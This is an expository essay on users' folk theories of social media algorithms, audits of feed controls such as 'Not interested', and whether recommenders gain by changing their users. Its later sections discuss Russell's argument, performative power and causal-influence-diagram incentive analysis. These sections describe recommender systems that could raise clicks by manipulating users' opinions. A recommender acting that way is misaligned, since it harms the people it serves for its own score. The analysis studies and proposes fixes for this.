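Asking for a comparison yields less detail. If someone likens her feed to a nosy neighbour, she probably feels watched, but the comparison doesn't reveal what she thinks will happen if she likes her cousin's photo. It also doesn't show that she thinks the feed has motives. People call a stuck lid a brute without believing that it bears them ill will. A researcher who offers "spy" and "servant" as possible answers, or asks what the algorithm is trying to do, will get answers that imply intentions, whatever the participant thought beforehand. It is safer to ask what would happen to a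 particular post, as Eslami's team did with Sarah, and wait to see whether the participant mentions aims.

Bucher (2016) focused more on feelings than on explanations. She begins with Jessa, who has just moved to New York with her boyfriend and is sleeping on an air mattress that keeps going flat. Jessa looks for apartments online while he looks at mattresses on Amazon, and one morning she scrolls through her Facebook feed. Bucher argues that to understand the power of algorithms, researchers need to examine how algorithms make people feel in moments like this. Her term "algorithmic imaginary" covers how people respond to what an algorithm seems to be doing, whether or not they know what it does. She argues that these responses help shape Facebook's algorithm itself.

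The idea is looser than a folk theory, which makes it useful for including users who feel uneasy but have no explanation. Its weakness is that a feeling contains no prediction about the next post that anyone could check against the ranking.

### Theories about identity and influence

The ten Facebook theories are mostly about friends, likes and settings. On TikTok, where most of what people watch comes from strangers, researchers have found theories about how the platform categorizes its users and which of them it hides.

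Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, studied TikTok users who believed that the platform suppressed people with marginalized identities. These users chose whom to follow and what to share partly to make their own feeds match who they were. They also wanted to influence other people's feeds, hoping to help creators they thought TikTok was suppressing. A belief like Fresh Blood would be unlikely to lead people to act on behalf of strangers in this way.

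A wrong guess can harm some users. DeVito (2021) describes a user choosing visibility and audience settings, where a mistake could lead to embarrassment, harassment or physical threats. She relies on her folk theory because the platform doesn't show her clearly who her audience will be.

A more recent study deals with Instagram. Ytre-Arne and Moe had proposed in 2020 that people hold five folk theories of algorithms, which they called confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. In plainer terms, people think that algorithms narrow what they see, that they are handy, that they treat people crudely, that they are hard to grasp, and that they take advantage of users. Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They found all five theories and added three:

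- Controllable: users believe that they can influence or manage their algorithm.
- Representative: users think that a feed reflects a person's interests and identity, and they use other people's feeds to judge what those people are like.
- Influential: users believe that the algorithm shapes people's perceptions, opinions and behaviour.

Prenga and Horneber consider the three new theories distinctive to highly personalized social media. This is doubtful for the first, because Facebook users in 2013 already believed that they could control their feeds by interacting with friends (the Personal Engagement theory) or changing settings (the Control Panel theory). The representative theory looks newer, since a feed of strangers' videos could seem to show what a user is like, while a feed of friends' posts mostly shows whom she knows. The influential theory is close to the complaint "the algorithm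 wants me angry", but it doesn't attribute a desire to the algorithm.

It is less surprising that the original five theories reappeared, because the researchers set out to adapt an existing framework, and an analyst who starts with five labels will usually find something to put under each. The sample of 20 interviews is also too small to estimate how many Instagram users hold any of the eight theories.

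Matching theories across platforms also takes a good deal of judgement. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) compares its participants' belief that YouTube considers when and where people watch to the Eye of Providence, a theory from Facebook. It also puts "My Watch History" under Global Popularity, although a person's own viewing history seems closer to Personal Engagement. Other Facebook theories hardly transfer. Fresh Blood, for example, needs a feed made up mostly of friends' posts, and Instagram no longer has one.

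### Steering the feed

The 2016 paper takes its title from a habit of one participant in the Facebook study. She would like a friend's post and then hide it, explaining, "I like it but I don't necessarily want to know all about it". She liked the post for her friend's sake, then hid it because she expected the algorithm to respond to the like by showing her more of the same.

Others withheld likes or gave them to influence what the feed showed. One user sometimes deliberately avoided interacting with people to keep their posts out of the user's own feed. Four tried to influence other people's feeds, for example by commenting on their own stories, because they thought comments would help a story reach more people. Eslami and her co-authors also cite earlier research on teenagers who put product names in their posts because they believed that Facebook favoured commercial words. In another case,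 people blocked new mothers who they thought were posting too many baby pictures. The mothers weren't posting that many, but Facebook kept showing the pictures because other users liked them.

When asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants drew only on the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories, according to Quartz. Eight of the 40 could think of no method. A user who believes in Randomness sees no way to influence the feed, and one who believes in the Eye of Providence may think trying is pointless.

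Two to six months after the laboratory sessions, the researchers emailed the participants to ask whether they now used Facebook differently. Thirty replied, and 21 said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had started using feed settings, mostly the option to sort by newest. Ten had changed how they treated their friends' posts. Some gave fewer likes, while others gave more to keep a friend's posts in their feed. One woman stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

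These are self-reports, and people who had changed something may have been more willing to reply. But even if all ten who didn't reply had changed nothing, slightly more than half of the group would have changed their behaviour after a session of one to three hours. This is also the best answer to the worry that the laboratory session created the theories, because even if it did, people went on to use them afterwards.

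By 2025, some users were routinely steering their recommendations. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing photos and videos, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching a video to the end, which users are assumed to give without thinking. Li and her colleagues found that people often gave implicit feedback deliberately, by clicking on posts to get more like them or skipping quickly past things they disliked. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback.

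Users mostly used the explicit buttons to remove inappropriate posts or make the feed more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they tended to rely on deliberate clicks, skips and searches. Ariela, an illustrative user in the paper, skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys because her feeds have become repetitive. A recommender that learns from her behaviour has no direct way to distinguish those skips from real dislike. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms may misinterpret such strategies and become less accurate as a result.

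People don't always trust buttons such as "Not Interested." *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app, cites earlier studies in which users reported that the button failed to stop unwanted and possibly harmful videos. Whether or not they were right, a user who believes the button doesn't work has good reason to use skips and searches instead.

People also change what they post. Some replace words they expect the platform to penalize, a practice known as algospeak. Others post a screenshot of an article instead of a link, so that people can read it without sending traffic to its website.

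The examples so far involve one person managing one feed, or at most a few friends' feeds, but millions of pop fans try to influence algorithms together. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years, from 2021 to 2023, observing 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, each with more than 100,000 followers. They interviewed all 43 organizers, held three focus groups and spoke to 15 ordinary members. The organizers develop and test ideas about what a platform counts, persuade other fans, and assign tasks such as liking, reposting or playing a song repeatedly with the sound off. Ordinary fans carry out the tasks but have little say in the strategy.

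Long observation suits this kind of theory better than a single interview. An ordinary member might explain the ranking poorly because she works from a list of tasks, and only the organizers need to know the theory behind it. Observation can also mislead, since people who run successful campaigns for a living idol are unlikely to play down what they achieve. But some of the effects are visible from outside. In December 2020, the Chinese platform Weibo moved entertainment to a separate list after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities up its list of trending topics. The South Korean music service Melon counted muted plays in its rankings until 2023, so fans who believed that a silent play was as good as any other were right until then.

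## Checking people's theories against the system

The fans who played songs with the sound off held a belief that was easy to check, because Melon either counted silent plays or it didn't. Most theories about feeds are harder to check, and most researchers who collect them don't try. They want to learn what worries users and how designers could help, and a mistaken theory is as useful for that as a correct one. They also have no reliable account of how the system works to compare the theories with. Some theories can't be tested at all, because any post would fit them. The belief that a feed shows whatever the platform wants people to see is an example.

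Researchers can check people's theories against a ranking algorithm they wrote themselves. They know how it works, but it may not match any algorithm that a platform uses. They can also ask users to download and donate their viewing histories. These come from real people on a real feed, but they don't show what the feed would have contained if someone had behaved differently. An audit can show this by using fake accounts, known as sock puppets. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes the usual method, in which researchers write scripts that operate the accounts and record what the platform recommends to each. Researchers can make two sock puppets behave identically except for one action, but sock puppets have no tastes of their own.

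### Predicting 25 known algorithms

Popowski and colleagues wrote 25 algorithms for ranking posts. They recruited 1,250 participants in the United States through two websites for paid studies and assigned about 50 to each algorithm. The posts were all about politics and came from the home feeds of X users. Each participant studied a feed with posts her algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. She was not told the rule. She then practised on pairs of new posts, with feedback after each guess, and finally guessed without it. She earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15 out of 30.

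The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions:

- Available: the idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind. Likes are available because the app displays them on every post, while few people would think of counting commas.
- Compact: the ranking follows one idea, or several that people treat as one, as they do when they lump likes, views and reposts together as "engagement".
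- Aligned: the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. A ranking by humour fails this condition for anyone who finds different things funny.

A ranking can meet all three conditions without simple code. The ranking by severe toxicity met them using a deep learning model, while a ranking by number of commas requires only counting but fails the first.

| Ranking rule | Condition it fails |
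|---|---|
| Most likes; newest first; severe toxicity; factual presentation; writing quality | None |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available |
| Likes minus twenty times reposts, divided by views | Compact |
| Likes, with random errors added to the counts | Aligned |

Participants chose the right post 85 percent of the time when all three conditions held and 54 percent of the time when at least one failed, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was at least 79.6 percent for each of the five algorithms that met every condition and at most 61.6 percent for each of the other twenty. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no statistically significant benefit.

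The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the study's design helped widen it. The researchers classified the algorithms themselves and picked clear cases, some of them admittedly contrived. Where they added random errors, even a participant who had found the rule would sometimes have guessed wrong. The two posts in each pair also had very different ranks, so participants never had to order posts with similar ranks, as they would to predict the exact order of a real feed.

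The feeds were the same for everyone and never changed, and participants had about twenty minutes to learn what users normally work out over weeks or months. Popowski and colleagues expect many commercial rankings to be hard to predict because they aren't compact. X's ranking looks like an example, with its dozens of predicted reactions and its special rules for repeated authors and small accounts. The experiment didn't test personalized feeds, for which "it picks what I like" might be a good theory.

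### The theories people fell back on

Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed, and two of the researchers rated how well each description matched the actual rule. People with a completely correct theory got 97.5 percent of their predictions right, so applying the rule was easy once they had found it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a theory that matched strongly or completely, and 125 of these were working with algorithms that met all three conditions. The paper reports this as 61 percent of the participants working with such algorithms, but there were five of these groups with about 50 people each, so 125 is about half.

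When people couldn't find the rule, they usually guessed engagement. Of the participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44 percent thought it played a part. Smaller numbers wrongly suspected the date of the post (19 percent), its partisan leaning (17 percent) or how controversial it was (6 percent). This is a reason to be cautious about the interview studies. A user who says that Facebook favours posts with many likes may have noticed a pattern in her feed, or she may be naming the number that Facebook shows under every post.

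About half of the participants named a single feature. Others started with one and added more when a practice question proved them wrong. One participant, for example, began with the posting time and then added replies, reposts and likes. Participants who named several features rarely explained how the features combined, which made their theories hard to refute. Participants whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55 percent, and the number of features in the theory made little difference to their scores.

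Yet some wrong theories worked very well. In the likes condition, ranking the posts by replies, reposts or views would have given the same answer for every pair as ranking by likes. One participant put shorter posts first and got 87 percent right, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Two others got nearly perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. In all, 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

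### Which actions change a TikTok feed

Many TikTok users believe that liking a video immediately brings more videos like it. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, using the viewing histories of 100 users. Of these users, 66 also supplied lists of videos they had liked, and 54 supplied lists of videos they had shared. The researchers used an AI model to convert 2.65 million videos into lists of numbers so they could measure how much any two videos differed in content. Two clips about video games, for example, were 28 units apart, and each was about 57 units from a concert clip.

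The researchers compared the ten videos before each like with the ten after it. If the belief were true, the later videos should have been closer to the liked one. They were on average 4.6 units further away than the earlier videos, and the difference was 5.3 for shares. With a hundred videos on each side, the differences shrank to 0.35 and 0.54, but the later videos were still further away. Masood and colleagues suggest that a run of similar videos may put people in the mood to like one, or that TikTok may try out other subjects after a like.

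If the first explanation is right and people tend to press "like" near the end of a run, the run would have ended soon anyway, and it might have ended even sooner without the like. A viewing history doesn't show what would have happened if the user hadn't pressed it. These users also saw 332 videos a day on average, so a hundred videos is less than a third of a day's viewing, and a like that took effect a week later would not show up. The histories are therefore good evidence against an instant, visible effect, but weak evidence that likes don't matter.

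An earlier audit, Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), did find effects. It used scripted accounts to vary location, language, likes, follows and watching. Follows and watch time influenced the feed most, according to the summary in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. The analysis of donated histories didn't test follows, so it can neither confirm nor refute that finding about them. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined data from real users with scripted accounts and found that the degree of personalization varies between users. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated and extended both studies and found that such results reproduce poorly and don't stay valid for long. A user who learned how to train her feed from one of these audits may therefore be relying on outdated findings.

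The donated histories also suggest why people could keep believing that a like has an instant effect even if it has none. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content. On any day, a typical user spent about half her viewing time on five groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Someone who liked a cooking video last night and finds a new mix this morning has seen a real change, and her like is an obvious explanation.

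### Testing the buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls remove unwanted videos. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* draws on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that placed a "Stop Recommending" button on video thumbnails. For participants in the experiment, pressing it sent YouTube one of four real signals or, in the control group, nothing. Since everyone pressed the same button, their faith in a particular control couldn't affect the comparison. Engadget gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented:

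| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla also asked participants what happened after they used the controls. According to TechRadar, 39.3 percent had seen no change, 27.6 percent said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23 percent had mixed results, often because the videos disappeared and then came back. Mozilla reports that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all, and adds, "They're right." Its own figures contradict this, since blocking a channel removed more than two in five unwanted recommendations, though that may be far too few.

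According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, an unsigned article, YouTube replied that Mozilla's method ignored how the site's controls work. The objection has some force, because Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled one the user had rejected. If "Not interested" is meant to remove one video, it could do that and still score badly. But then people who press it to get rid of a subject have a false theory of what the button does, which its label does little to correct.

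*When 'For You' Isn't For You* reports a more tightly controlled test of TikTok's mobile app. The researchers recorded what an account's app sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, which gave several "clones" the same viewing history. They first trained accounts to receive cooking, fitness or sports-betting videos. After 25 videos from a search and 200 from the feed, 44.5 percent of the cooking account's feed videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5 percent for an untrained account.

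In the first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16 percent for clones that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for clones that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an untrained account. In 15 further runs across the three subjects, "Not interested" reduced the subject more than skipping did in ten and about as much in the other five. Skipping therefore works for users who want to steer their feeds, but "Not interested" usually works better.

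These results need not conflict with the many complaints that "Not interested" fails. The scripts rejected every video on the subject, and they never liked, followed or commented. A person also has to find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. At a rate of 4.75 percent, someone who watches 300 videos a day would still see about 14 on the subject she had rejected, so she might reasonably call the button broken even though a statistician would call it effective.

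The videos can also return. After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts start watching the rejected subject again. Of the 15 accounts that had been skipping it, 11 then received significantly more of it than a clone that kept skipping. The same happened to 5 of the 15 that had used "Not interested". A user who says the videos came back may therefore be right without realizing that her own watching helped bring them back.

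Official audits sometimes test much less. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must pay for independent audits, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the resulting reports. The accounting firm EY inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that users could find and change the option easily, which could be true even if the option did nothing.

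### Explanations and written requests

Platforms could also correct people's theories by telling them why a post appeared. TikTok introduced explanations for individual videos, which it said were "to help people understand why a particular video has been recommended to them" (quoted in Pixel Envy). Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared these explanations with the behaviour of scripted accounts. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34 percent of its recommended videos with "You commented on similar videos". Other reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. These may be true, but they don't explain why a user got one popular video and not another.

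A false explanation may do more harm than no explanation, because users draw on outside information when they build theories, and a statement from TikTok itself would seem the best information available. Someone who believed this explanation might stop commenting in order to change her feed, even though her comments may have had nothing to do with the recommendation.

Written requests would instead have the software follow the user's idea. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that people type instructions such as "show me more posts about PEPFAR", the American programme against AIDS. The platform would keep the instructions in a log, where users could edit them or turn each one up or down. A request like this should easily meet the first two of Popowski's conditions, since the user thought of the idea herself and can keep it simple.

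Aligning a feed with what its user wants is harder. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people who define a feed in words often fail to foresee gaps and edge cases. Someone who asks for "less politics" may not have considered whether a post about school meals counts. The researchers therefore developed an interview that helps people find such cases before the software builds the feed. In test sessions for *Bonsai*, a tool that creates feeds from written descriptions, participants were asked how they thought the software generated their feed and whether they felt in control.

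Users who feel in control of their feeds may not be, as the arguments over YouTube's buttons show. If a commercial platform combined users' written requests with predicted engagement, the ranking would reflect both, and users couldn't tell from the feed how much their requests counted. Researchers could find out by cloning an account, entering a request in only one clone, and comparing the feeds.

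### Predicting the feed and knowing how it works

A theory can predict a ranking without describing what produces it. In the likes condition, a participant who thought that replies decided the order would have lost no points. Her mistake would matter only if she acted on it, for example by persuading ten friends to reply to her post without liking it. The post would gain replies but keep the same rank, because replies had predicted rank only as long as they rose and fell with likes.

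A theory can also be right about the mechanism but useless for prediction. One of Popowski's algorithms took likes, subtracted twenty times the reposts and divided by views. "It's based on engagement" is true of that ranking, but anyone who put the most reposted post first would often have been wrong. Likewise, a user who says X rewards engagement is correct, but she can't predict from that which of two posts will come first in her feed.

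Rough prediction is enough for casual browsing. Popowski and colleagues contrast a person who wants entertainment with one who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. The second person needs to know exactly where the platform draws the line between acceptable and inappropriate posts, and a theory that is right about most posts could still be wrong about the only ones she cares about. Someone deciding whether to quit a platform may need only a broad theory, as long as it is true.

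To steer a feed, a user has to know how her actions affect it. Cloned accounts are better evidence of these effects than donated histories, because the histories show only what tends to follow a like, whether or not the like caused it.

Understanding the mechanism matters most to critics and regulators. If angry posts fill a feed because the formula rewards replies, the company can respond by giving replies less weight, but that change may do little if the posts are there because the user's friends are angry. The theory that "the algorithm wants me angry" could predict tomorrow's feed equally well in both cases.

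## Working out whether a recommender gains by changing its users

Third, angry posts could fill a feed because a user who becomes angrier may click more next month. A system that counts next month's clicks would then score higher by making her angry now. Stuart Russell made an argument of this kind in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeated it in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures.

Russell thinks an algorithm that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of her, does better by making people more predictable than by showing them what they already like, because it can then find items they will almost certainly click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the algorithm learns to change users' minds, and he lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the first lecture, as New Statesman (2021) reports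 it, he said only that such people "seemed to be" more predictable. According to Computing's *Social media*, he also said that these algorithms don't know that humans exist. His argument therefore requires only that the algorithm's score rise when people change, not that the software understand them or wish them harm.

| Step in the argument | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| The system chooses items to maximize clicks | About the world: how engineers built it |
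| More predictable users click more | Mathematics, under a condition explained below |
| People with extreme views are more predictable | About the world: how people behave |
| Recommendations can make people more extreme | About the world: how people change |
| The policy that earns the most clicks changes users | Mathematics, if the clicks gained later exceed those lost now |
| The system finds that policy | About the world: how well it learns |

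Russell doesn't specify which clicks count toward click-through. If the recommender is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the next click, it gains nothing by changing how users will click later, so his argument fails even if everything he says about people is true.

He also describes the goal too simply, since engagement is only a proxy. According to *ranking by engagement* (2023), a post on how platforms rank content, company leaders care most about whether users stay for the long run. A company with this aim could still gain by turning its users into people who come back more often, so the argument holds, but extremism is no longer the obvious result.

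### Why a predictable user is worth more

Suppose a feed has room for one video a day, about either chess or football. Each day Ann would click on only one of the two, depending on a mood that the recommender can't detect, so it gets a click from her half the time whatever it shows. Bea always clicks on chess and never on football, so the recommender can get a click from her every day. Both women would click on half the videos in stock. If the recommender could give Ann tastes like Bea's, it would double its clicks from her without making her any keener on videos.

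A man who never clicks on anything is as predictable as Bea, but the recommender gains nothing from him. Predictability helps the recommender only if the platform has something that the person predictably clicks on. Committed partisans may well meet this condition, since political posts are plentiful, but finding out whether they are easier to predict than committed gardeners would take measurements, which Russell's passage doesn't give.

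### A choice between two items

A user clicks on item A with probability 0.5 whenever it appears. She clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time, but seeing it changes her so that she would click on it with probability 0.7 the next time. The recommender makes two recommendations and gives the second click a weight of g.

- Showing A twice earns 0.5 + 0.5g.
- Showing B twice earns 0.4 + 0.7g.

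B scores higher than A when 0.4 + 0.7g exceeds 0.5 + 0.5g, which happens when g is above 0.5. A myopic recommender, for which g is 0, picks A. If the recommender gives the second click full weight, so that g is 1, it picks B, which yields 1.1 expected clicks instead of 1.0.

Now suppose that B changes her less, so that her probability of clicking on it rises only to 0.52. Over two recommendations, B yields at most 0.92 expected clicks and A yields 1.0. B loses 0.1 of a click at the first step and gains 0.02 at each later one, so without discounting it yields more in total only after more than five later steps. If the sequence never ends and each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, B yields more only when that fraction is above five sixths, or about 0.83.

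Her liking for B grew by 12 percentage points, but the recommender gained only 2, because the first 10 only made her like B as much as A. If her liking for B had stopped at 0.5, no horizon would have been long enough to make showing B worthwhile. The better a platform serves someone's present tastes, the more an item has to change those tastes to be worth showing.

Six more videos take only a few minutes on TikTok, so a recommender can gain from even a small change in a user if the change lasts, but not if it wears off after three videos.

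### Noise and present tastes

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user zdgroff (2021) quoted Russell and asked, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that current ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard to zdgroff, who expected any gain from it to be "swamped by" noise and by the gains from showing people what they already want to click on.

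The point about present tastes restates the arithmetic of A and B. The point about noise is whether a system could detect the gain at all. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a click rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4 takes about 390 people in each group, and distinguishing 0.52 from 0.50 takes about 9,800. A large platform has far more users than that. It is harder for the system to work out which item changed a person, because she sees hundreds of others before the click that shows the change.

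A commenter called nora replied that there is strong pressure towards the behaviour Russell describes if people's preferences are malleable and recommenders are strong enough to detect it, and thought both conditions were probably met. The reply is a clear statement of the question, but those two conditions were already in doubt, and nora gave no evidence for either.

Ozzie Gooen compared recommenders to news organisations, which many people believe have made their relatives more extreme. If news channels can change preferences, a recommender that leads people to them can too. zdgroff answered that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and that such channels presumably work through long exposure. To have the same effect, a recommender would have to suggest many videos, and the clicks on those videos would affect its reward far more than any later change in the viewer. Gooen also questioned the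 distinction between preferences and information, asking whether a disagreement about abortion would be one of preferences or of information.

A simpler explanation, from reallyeli, is that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it, without the system gaining anything by planning the change. zdgroff also favoured this account. To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli suggested letting an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer click on but that polarizes those who do. This is nearly the choice between A and B. A recommender that picked the polarizing item would give up clicks now, which the simpler explanation can't account for.

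Nobody in the thread gave a measurement of how much a recommender had changed anyone's preferences, but the replies show that Russell's argument can be valid and still describe an effect too small to matter.

### Slow changes that engineers have measured

Google's advertising staff had already found a way to measure small, slow changes in users, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. For about three months, one group sees a changed selection of advertisements on Google's search page while another sees the usual one. Both groups then get identical treatment. If one group still clicks more, the earlier advertisements must have changed the people in it.

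The method gave repeatable results. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking function to account for this, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half.

Hohnhold and colleagues agree that long-term effects are often much subtler than immediate ones, which can easily hide them, so the worry about noise is reasonable. But a good experiment still detected the change. However, the results are averages over large groups, and they may not reflect a change in preferences. Someone who has learned that Google's advertisements tend to lead to useful pages knows something new but may want the same things as before.

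Learning how recommendations change users is harder from a stream of clicks than from an experiment planned by statisticians. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, studied this problem in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. In their simple model, a recommender chooses between "Chocolate", which gets more engagement now but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction, and "Kale", which does the reverse. The recommender can't observe satisfaction directly. When the researchers added noise and ran a standard reinforcement learning method ten times, its estimates for the two items were almost indistinguishable except when satisfaction was very high, and the resulting policies were extremely poor.

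To fix this, they made the recommender repeat each choice several times, or penalized it for switching. The effect of one Chocolate is too small to distinguish from noise, but the effects of ten in a row add up. They proved that this helps under certain conditions and tested it on stylized users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) presents this as a sign that the long-horizon problem can be solved, but says real-world studies may be needed.

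Mladenov and colleagues count the ability to create new interests in users, or to raise their satisfaction, among the main attractions of reinforcement learning for recommenders. In their model, provocative items reduce engagement in the long run, so a recommender that planned ahead would often show fewer of them. Even if Russell is right that a long horizon rewards changing people, it doesn't necessarily reward making them more extreme.

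### A ceiling on the gain

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) derive an upper limit on how much a company can gain by changing people. They distinguish learning, in which a company fits its predictions to people as they are, from steering, in which it moves people towards more predictable and profitable behaviour. A platform could steer viewers by recommending addictive videos. It could also steer creators by rewarding those who keep making similar videos, so that their audiences become more predictable.

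Suppose a company replaces an old model φ with a new model θ. Write R(φ, θ) for the new model's average error on people as they behaved under the old one, and R(θ, θ) for its error on people as they behave once it is running. Then:

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The equation is true by definition, but it separates the two strategies. Training on past records reduces the first term on the right. The bracket contains the effect of people's response to the new model, and a company can exploit this effect only if it tests or models how they respond.

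Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by any action available to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, steering can outperform learning by at most a constant times this power. A company with no performative power can therefore only optimize for current conditions, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) states.

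So measurement can in principle settle zdgroff's doubt, because if recommendations hardly change people, a recommender can't gain much by changing them, however well it plans. But a large change in users doesn't guarantee a large gain. When B's click probability rose by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52, the recommender gained only 0.02 per later recommendation. The measure also counts any change in behaviour, including extra clicks on a video merely because it moved up the screen, so a platform can have a lot of performative power without changing anyone's preferences.

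Competition might reduce this power. In one of their models, a monopoly has the most power, and two companies offering perfect substitutes can have none. But that model describes people who adjust themselves to get a more favorable prediction, as a creator might shorten her videos to rank higher. It doesn't show that being able to switch from TikTok to Instagram protects viewers' tastes.

### Drawing the incentive

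Outsiders rarely know click probabilities like those of A and B, but they can still check whether a recommender could gain by changing its users. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this. The method starts with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. One point stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (the score it is supposed to maximize), and the rest for whatever else matters. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second.

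One of their examples is a system that chooses a series of posts to get clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but not to polarize her so that she clicks more predictably. The part of the diagram that matters here has two routes:

```
posts shown → user's opinions → clicks
posts shown → clicks
```

The lower route is ordinary recommending, in which the user clicks on a post because it interests her. On the upper route, posts change the user's opinions, and her new opinions affect what she clicks on. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict. If so, posts that arouse strong emotions could raise the click rate.

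A diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The user's opinions are on such a path, except for those she held before she saw the feed. Those earlier opinions affect her clicks, and the system would score higher if it could choose them, but no post can change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes an older definition for including things that a system can't feasibly achieve, which made incentives look stronger than they were.

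The path rule is based on a definition that compares two expected scores. The first is the expected score when the system follows an optimal policy and nothing is altered. The second is the expected score when the user sees the same posts but has the opinions she would have formed after seeing different ones. If the two scores differ under every optimal policy, the system has a control incentive on her opinions.

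In the first version of the A and B example, where both clicks count in full, the best policy shows B twice and earns 1.1. If the user saw B twice but kept the opinions she would have had after seeing A, she would click with probability 0.4 each time, for a total of 0.8. The 0.3 difference comes entirely from changing her opinions, so the recommender has a control incentive.

In the version where B reaches only 0.52, the best policy for two recommendations is to show A twice. If seeing B has no effect on how much she likes A, the score stays at 1.0 when she is given the opinions she would have had after seeing B, so there is no control incentive. Yet the diagram is the same in both versions. A path means that some set of probabilities would create the incentive, and if there is no path, no set would. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing which variables affect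 which, and that it can't compare the strengths of incentives. Because of this second limitation, the method can't be used to answer the objection that the gains are too small.

The diagram does clarify why the time horizon matters. If utility counts only the click on the current post, opinions that change after that click can't affect it. The diagram then has no arrow from opinions to utility, so there is no control incentive.

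### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the incentive to change users while still basing the reward on clicks. Engineers train a separate model of the user's preferences, keep it fixed, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of those the user makes.

```
posts shown → user's opinions
posts shown → predicted clicks ← fixed model of the user
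```

Posts can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. A model of the user from before she saw B would predict 0.4 for B every time. Showing B twice would then earn 0.8 and showing A twice would earn 1.0, so the recommender would choose A however much B might change her. It would still favor posts she likes, because those have the highest predicted clicks.

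This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If engineers trained it on people who had just seen B, it could learn that a second B gets a click with probability 0.7, and the recommender would again gain by changing her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. An ordinary engagement predictor may not meet this condition. X's predictor, for example, takes the user's recent reactions as input, so its predictions change as she does. A predictor like that could restore the incentive to change users in a recommender that planned several posts ahead.

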